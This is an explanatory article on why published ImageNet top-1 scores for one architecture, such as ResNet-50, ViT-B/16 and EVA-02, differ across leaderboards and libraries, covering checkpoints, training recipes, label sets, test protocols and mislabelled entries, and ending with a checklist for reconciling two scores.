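Leaderboards usually list a model by the name of its architecture, but one architecture can have many checkpoints with very different scores. Published scores for ResNet-50 range from 75.3% to 83.2%, and those for ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, from 79.1% to 88.6%. Some differences have other causes, such as corrected labels, averaging over several crops, or a copying mistake. Separate tests of the same checkpoint can give almost identical scores when the method is the same, as with one version of EVA-02, whose two public scores differ by only one correctly classified photograph.

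### Where the scores come from

Some leaderboards copy their scores from papers. Papers with Code was the best known, and OpenCodePapers has a similar table. Usually the team that built a model also tested it, choosing the image size and number of crops. A score can also come from a rival team that retrained the model as a baseline for its own work.

Developers of software libraries test the checkpoints they distribute. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives single-crop scores for more than 100 sets of weights, and Keras has a similar list. The developers of timm test their models on the ImageNet validation set and on five other sets of images or labels, according to OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a copy of timm's documentation on a Chinese code-hosting site. They report results for the ReaL labels separately from those for the original labels.

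A library's score is easier to check than a paper's, because anyone can download the weights and rerun the test. But a library's maintainers can test only models whose weights they have. The highest score in PyTorch's table is 88.552%, about 2.5 points below the record, partly because Google has not released the record models.

Secondary trackers, such as Stanford University's yearly AI Index and the research group Epoch AI, collect scores that others have published for many benchmarks. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K* page mixes scores from papers with at least one from PyTorch. Many rows list only an organisation as the source, such as "google-research", so a reader can't tell which paper or checkpoint a score belongs to.

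### Papers with Code and its successors

Papers with Code linked papers to their code and ranked models on each benchmark. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, it began in 2018 and its owner, Meta, closed it around 24 July 2025. The old address then redirected to Hugging Face. An archive of the data remains on GitHub, but nobody updates it.

CodeSOTA offers a replacement for Papers with Code, so it has an interest in presenting the old service as finished. However, someone who had managed Papers with Code at Meta gave a similar account on the technology forum Hacker News (2026), writing that the company had abandoned its mission and let it "rot".

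OpenCodePapers has a long table listing each model's paper, score, number of weights and date. Among its ImageNet results above 76.3%, the newest is from March 2025, a few months before Papers with Code closed. This suggests that the table is largely old Papers with Code data. If so, it also has the mistakes in that data.

CodeSOTA has a much shorter list. In November 2026, it gave every row a date in 2026, even the ResNets from 2015, so its dates don't show when a team achieved a result.

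In 2026, Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. He said on Hacker News that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that he checks the results. At the time, the site covered only papers he considered important. He mentioned leaderboards for speech recognition and object detection, among others, but did not mention one for ImageNet.

### ResNet-50

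*ResNet strikes back* sums up what determines a score in a short formula:

$$\text{accuracy}=f(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\mathcal{N})$$

Here 𝒜 is the architecture, 𝒯 is the training procedure, and 𝒩 is measurement noise, which includes the luck of picking the best of many settings. A name like "ResNet-50" specifies only the architecture.

The paper compares eight training recipes for ResNet-50. None of them uses extra images or a second network as a teacher, and all the tests use 224-pixel images:

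| Recipe | Passes through the training data | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper (2015) | 90 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch, older weights | 90 | 76.1% |
| FixRes | 120 | 77.0% |
| A3 | 100 | 78.1% |
| DeiT | 300 | 78.4% |
| FAMS | 400 | 79.5% |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4% |

A1, A2 and A3 are the paper's own recipes, and the others come from earlier work. The new recipes distort the training photographs more strongly. They also blend two photographs, or paste part of one onto another, and train the network to recognise the classes of both. Training on four graphics cards takes 110 hours with A1 and 15 hours with A3.

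PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights score 76.13%, while its newer ones, trained with yet another recipe, score 80.858%. In versions of the library that still accept it, the old option `pretrained=True` loads the older weights, while `weights="DEFAULT"` loads the newer ones. Two people can therefore report very different scores for "PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50". PyTorch also warns that the default weights may change in later versions. Its separate table of 8-bit models lists two more ResNet-50 scores, 75.92% and 80.282%.

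Scores go higher with extra data or help from another network. OpenCodePapers lists a ResNet-50 at 82.5% after pretraining on a very large image collection. Another reached 82.8% through distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. A third reached 83.2% with Meta Pseudo Labels, a method in which one network labels photographs for another. The table also has three rows labeled only "ResNet-50", which come from three papers with different training methods and have scores of 78.7%, 78.76% and 78.8%.

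Papers also often use the name "ResNet-50" for two slightly different architectures, the 2015 design and PyTorch's altered version, known as V1.5. PyTorch notes that the change improves accuracy, so it may explain part of the 0.8-point gap between the first two rows of the table.

Other variants have their own names, but even a named variant can have more than one score. ResNet-50-D, which changes a few layers, scores 77.16% on OpenCodePapers, while *ResNet strikes back* lists its published score as 79.3%. The scores probably differ because ResNet-50-D's developers reported one result for the new layers alone and another for the new layers with a better training recipe.

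Differences in training can reverse or erase one architecture's lead over another. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, has a published score of 77.1%, one point above PyTorch's older ResNet-50. When *ResNet strikes back* trained both with the A1 recipe, ResNet-50 led by 3.4 points. The base-sized vision transformer's published score of 81.8% is 5.7 points above the older ResNet-50, but both reached 80.4% with A1.

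These comparisons aren't neutral either, because the team designed A1 for ResNet-50. A recipe that suits one network can limit another's accuracy, and finding the best recipe for every network would be impractical. A leaderboard that compares architectures by their published scores therefore partly compares how much effort each team put into training.

### ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the base-sized vision transformer, with about 86 million weights and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. CodeSOTA lists it at 81.2% and OpenCodePapers at 88.6%, a difference of 3,700 correctly classified photographs.

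The 88.6% for ViT-B/16 comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), a paper about ViT-22B, a network more than 250 times as large. OpenCodePapers labels the same paper's ViT-L/16, the next size up, as "distilled from ViT-22B". ViT-B/16 was almost certainly distilled from ViT-22B too, but its row has no such label and correctly gives its size as 86 million weights, so readers can't tell from the row that a much larger network helped train it.

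There are several scores in between. PyTorch alone offers three ViT-B/16 checkpoints:

| Weights | How the network learned | Top-1 accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGENET1K_V1 | ImageNet-1k only | 81.072% | 17.56 |
| SWAG_LINEAR_V1 | Instagram photographs and hashtags, then a linear probe | 81.886% | 17.56 |
| SWAG_E2E_V1 | The same pretraining, then fine-tuning of all weights | 85.304% | 55.48 |

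The last two checkpoints start from the same pretrained network, but fine-tuning all its weights gives a score 3.4 points higher than training only a final layer. Larger images account for part of that gain and also roughly triple the computation the last checkpoint needs.

Another set of results separates the effects of image size and training data more clearly. OpenCodePapers lists four scores from the paper on DeiT III, an improved recipe for vision transformers. All four are for the base-sized network:

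| Training data | 224-pixel images | 384-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| The full ImageNet first | 85.7% | 86.7% |

Pretraining on the full ImageNet adds 1.7 to 1.9 points, and larger images add 1.0 to 1.2. Together they add 2.9 points without changing the basic architecture.

CodeSOTA's 81.2% is harder to trace because CodeSOTA doesn't name a paper or checkpoint. It describes the model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, another name for the full ImageNet, but DeiT III scored 4.5 points higher with the same kind of pretraining and small images. An older, weaker training recipe could explain the gap. But the score is also close to the 81.072% of PyTorch's checkpoint, which was trained only on ImageNet-1k, so CodeSOTA's description may be wrong.

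The lowest score, 79.1%, comes from a paper about a rival design that lists ViT-B/16 for comparison. A weak baseline makes a new design look better, even when both use the same dataset and image size, so a baseline score like this is worth comparing with the best published result for the same network.

### EVA-02

The names of timm's checkpoints describe the training as well as the architecture. In `eva02_large_patch14_448.mim_m38m_ft_in22k_in1k`, the part before the dot gives the architecture, patch size and image size. The part after the dot lists the stages of training. The network first learned to fill in hidden parts of 38 million images, then trained on the labels of the full ImageNet, and finally on those of ImageNet-1k.

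Hugging Face lists four checkpoints of this large EVA-02 network. They have the same number of weights and use 448-pixel images, and differ only in their training data:

| Images for the first stage | Then ImageNet-1k only | Then full ImageNet, then ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 89.626% | 89.946% |
| 38 million images from several collections | 89.570% | 90.054% |

Training on the labels of the full ImageNet raises the score in both rows, by 0.3 and 0.5 points. Using the larger set of images in the first stage lowers the score by 0.06 points in one column and raises it by 0.11 in the other, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

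In November 2026, CodeSOTA listed the large EVA-02 at 90.056%, just above the best of these scores, 90.054%. The difference is one photograph out of 50,000, with 45,028 correct answers instead of 45,027. The two scores almost certainly belong to the same checkpoint, since the next best score is 54 correct answers lower.

A different graphics card or software version could easily change the result for one photograph. In October 2025, timm's developers updated their ImageNet results and checked them with several versions of timm and PyTorch, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*. CodeSOTA may have copied a result from a different run, or someone may have mistyped the last digit.

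Volkov and colleagues report 90.7% for EVA-02 on the original labels, which is a larger discrepancy. This may be because they also count a prediction as correct when its class means the same as the label.

### The same checkpoint at 91.129%

*timm_speed_benchmark* (kentaroy47, 2021), a GitHub repository, lists the speed and "top1" accuracy of hundreds of timm models. It gives this EVA-02 checkpoint a third score, 91.129%, which would put it level with the record.

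A score of 91.129% can't be an ordinary ImageNet score, because it would mean 45,564.5 correct answers out of 50,000 photographs. Each correct answer adds 0.002 percentage points, so the third decimal must be even.

The ReaL labels are the obvious alternative. They cover only 46,837 photographs, and 42,682 correct answers would give 91.129%. This match alone would prove little, because almost half of all percentages with three decimal places can be produced by some whole number of correct answers out of 46,837.

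But 19 of the first 20 scores in kentaroy47's list are exactly what a whole number of correctly classified photographs out of 46,837 would give. The remaining score, 90.903%, misses by less than 0.00001 points, which could happen if it was rounded twice. The probability of at least 19 matches by chance is below one in 100,000.

The scores of two other models support this explanation. The list gives Noisy Student 90.561%, close to the 90.55% that Beyer and colleagues reported on the ReaL labels and well above its 88.4% on the original labels. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 has 86.442% in the list, compared with 80.858% on the original labels. The list therefore almost certainly shows ReaL scores under the heading "top1", probably because its author copied the wrong results file from timm.

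On the ReaL labels, the ResNet-50 trained with recipe A1 scores 86.541% in the list but 85.7% in *ResNet strikes back*. The scores probably differ because the list uses 288-pixel images for this network and the paper uses 224-pixel ones.

### Different tests in one ranking

The two sets of labels are easy to mix up because the best models score nearly the same on both. HyperAI's separate leaderboard for ReaL, *Image Classification On Imagenet Real*, lists MAWS, a transformer with 6.5 billion weights, at 91.1%. OpenCodePapers lists MAWS at 90.1% on the original labels, where the record is also 91.1%. HyperAI labels its table correctly, but someone who copied only the model and its score into a table for the original labels would wrongly show MAWS tied for first place.

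The difference is much larger for weaker models. OpenCodePapers lists "SimpleNetV1-9m-correct-labels" at 81.24%, just below the smallest Swin transformer at 81.3%. The SimpleNet has only 9.5 million weights, a third as many as the Swin. Its name suggests that its score is for corrected labels, while the Swin's is for the original ones. A ResNet-50 scores more than five points higher on the ReaL labels, so the SimpleNet would probably rank hundreds of places lower on the original labels.

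OpenCodePapers also mixes different ways of testing and adapting a network:

- A row called "VGG" has 76.3% top-1 and 93.2% top-5 accuracy, with no link to a paper. PyTorch's standard VGG-16 and VGG-19 score 71.6% and 72.4% on a single crop. The higher figures match a result that the VGG team reported for two networks combined, each tested on many views of every photograph.
- "kNN-CLIP", at 79.8%, classifies by nearest neighbours, while most of the rows around it are for networks trained on ImageNet's labels.
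- "TransBoost-ResNet50-StrikesBack" has 81.15%. TransBoost adapts a trained network to the test photographs before classifying them. It doesn't use their labels, but the other networks in the ranking normally don't see those photographs before the test at all.

None of these results is necessarily wrong, but a reader can't compare them directly with an ordinary single-crop score.

### Scores attached to the wrong model

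Some entries combine a real score with the wrong name or description:

| Leaderboard | Entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| CodeSOTA | "resnet-50-a3", 80.4% | 80.4% is the score of recipe A1; A3 reaches 78.1% |
| CodeSOTA | EfficientNetV2-L, 85.7%, "Pretrained on ImageNet-21K" | OpenCodePapers lists 85.7% without this pretraining and 86.8% with it |
| OpenCodePapers | "DeiT-B", 82.6% and 76.6% | The rows list 22 and 5 million weights, which fit the small and tiny versions; the base version has 86 million |
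| OpenCodePapers | "ResNet-RS-50", 84.4% | The row lists 192 million weights, far too many for a 50-layer ResNet |
| OpenCodePapers | "MAE (ViT-L)", 85.9% and 83.6% | One paper has two scores under the same name; the lower one probably belongs to the smaller ViT-B |

The first mistake is listing a 15-hour recipe with the accuracy of a 110-hour one. OpenCodePapers lists the correct accuracy for both, so comparing two leaderboards can reveal an error without checking the paper.

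The ResNet-RS-50 row seems to combine figures from two networks in the same family. Its 160-pixel image size and 4.6 billion operations fit a small network, but its 84.4% accuracy and number of weights fit a much larger one. The 270-layer version in the same table reaches 83.8%, so a 50-layer version is very unlikely to score higher.

These examples come from a search for suspicious entries, so they don't show how common such errors are. In most of these cases the number is real, and a reader can find which model it belongs to by looking it up in the original paper.

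Two leaderboards can also disagree because a source changed. For EfficientNet-B0, OpenCodePapers has 76.3% and CodeSOTA has 77.1%. Both probably come from the same paper, whose authors published higher scores in a later version. Similarly, CodeSOTA's 76.15% for the "Standard torchvision baseline" may come from an older edition of PyTorch's documentation, which now gives 76.13%. (Torchvision is the part of PyTorch that contains its vision models.)

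### How to reconcile two scores

The following order starts with the most common causes of large differences:

1. **Checkpoint.** Find the full name of the weights, not just the architecture. The number of weights is a quick check, since a difference of more than about 1% usually means a different network. An equal number doesn't prove that the checkpoints are the same.
2. **Training data.** Check whether the model learned only from ImageNet-1k or also from the full ImageNet, web images or a larger network's outputs. For ViT-B/16, this can change the score by several points.
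3. **Resolution.** Compare the image sizes in the test, and in training if the checkpoints differ. Going from 224 to 384 pixels added about one point for DeiT III.
4. **Label set.** Check whether the score uses the original labels or a corrected set. If it has three decimal places and the last digit is odd, it can't come from one test on all 50,000 photographs with the original labels.
5. **Protocol.** Check for multiple crops, several networks combined, a linear probe, nearest neighbours or zero-shot classification. For a language model, check how the researchers turned its answers into classes.
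6. **Source.** Look up the number in the original paper or the library's results file, and check that it's in the right row and comes from the same version.

If two sources use the same checkpoint, image size, labels and protocol, but their counts of correct answers differ by a few images, the gap needs no further explanation. A gap of about one percentage point suggests that they decoded or resized the images differently.

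For example, CodeSOTA lists ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, at 78.6%, while *ResNet strikes back* reports 82.7%, 4.1 points higher.

The two scores come from different checkpoints. The lower score belongs to the original network from 2015, and the higher one, 82.7%, to a network trained with a strengthened version of recipe A2. Both were trained only on ImageNet-1k and scored against the original labels, so neither extra data nor different labels can explain the gap. Resolution explains a little of it, because the 82.7% is for 256-pixel images, and the same checkpoint scores 82.4% at 224 pixels.

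The testing protocols also differ. CodeSOTA labels its score as a ten-crop average but ranks the network alongside others tested on one crop. OpenCodePapers lists the same result as 78.57% without mentioning the crops. Testing on ten crops probably raised the older score slightly, so the remaining 3.8-point gap may understate how much the new training recipe helped.

PyTorch reports single-crop scores for two ResNet-152 checkpoints, which allows a fairer comparison. The older checkpoint scores 78.312% and the newer one 82.284%, a gain of 4.0 points from retraining the same architecture.
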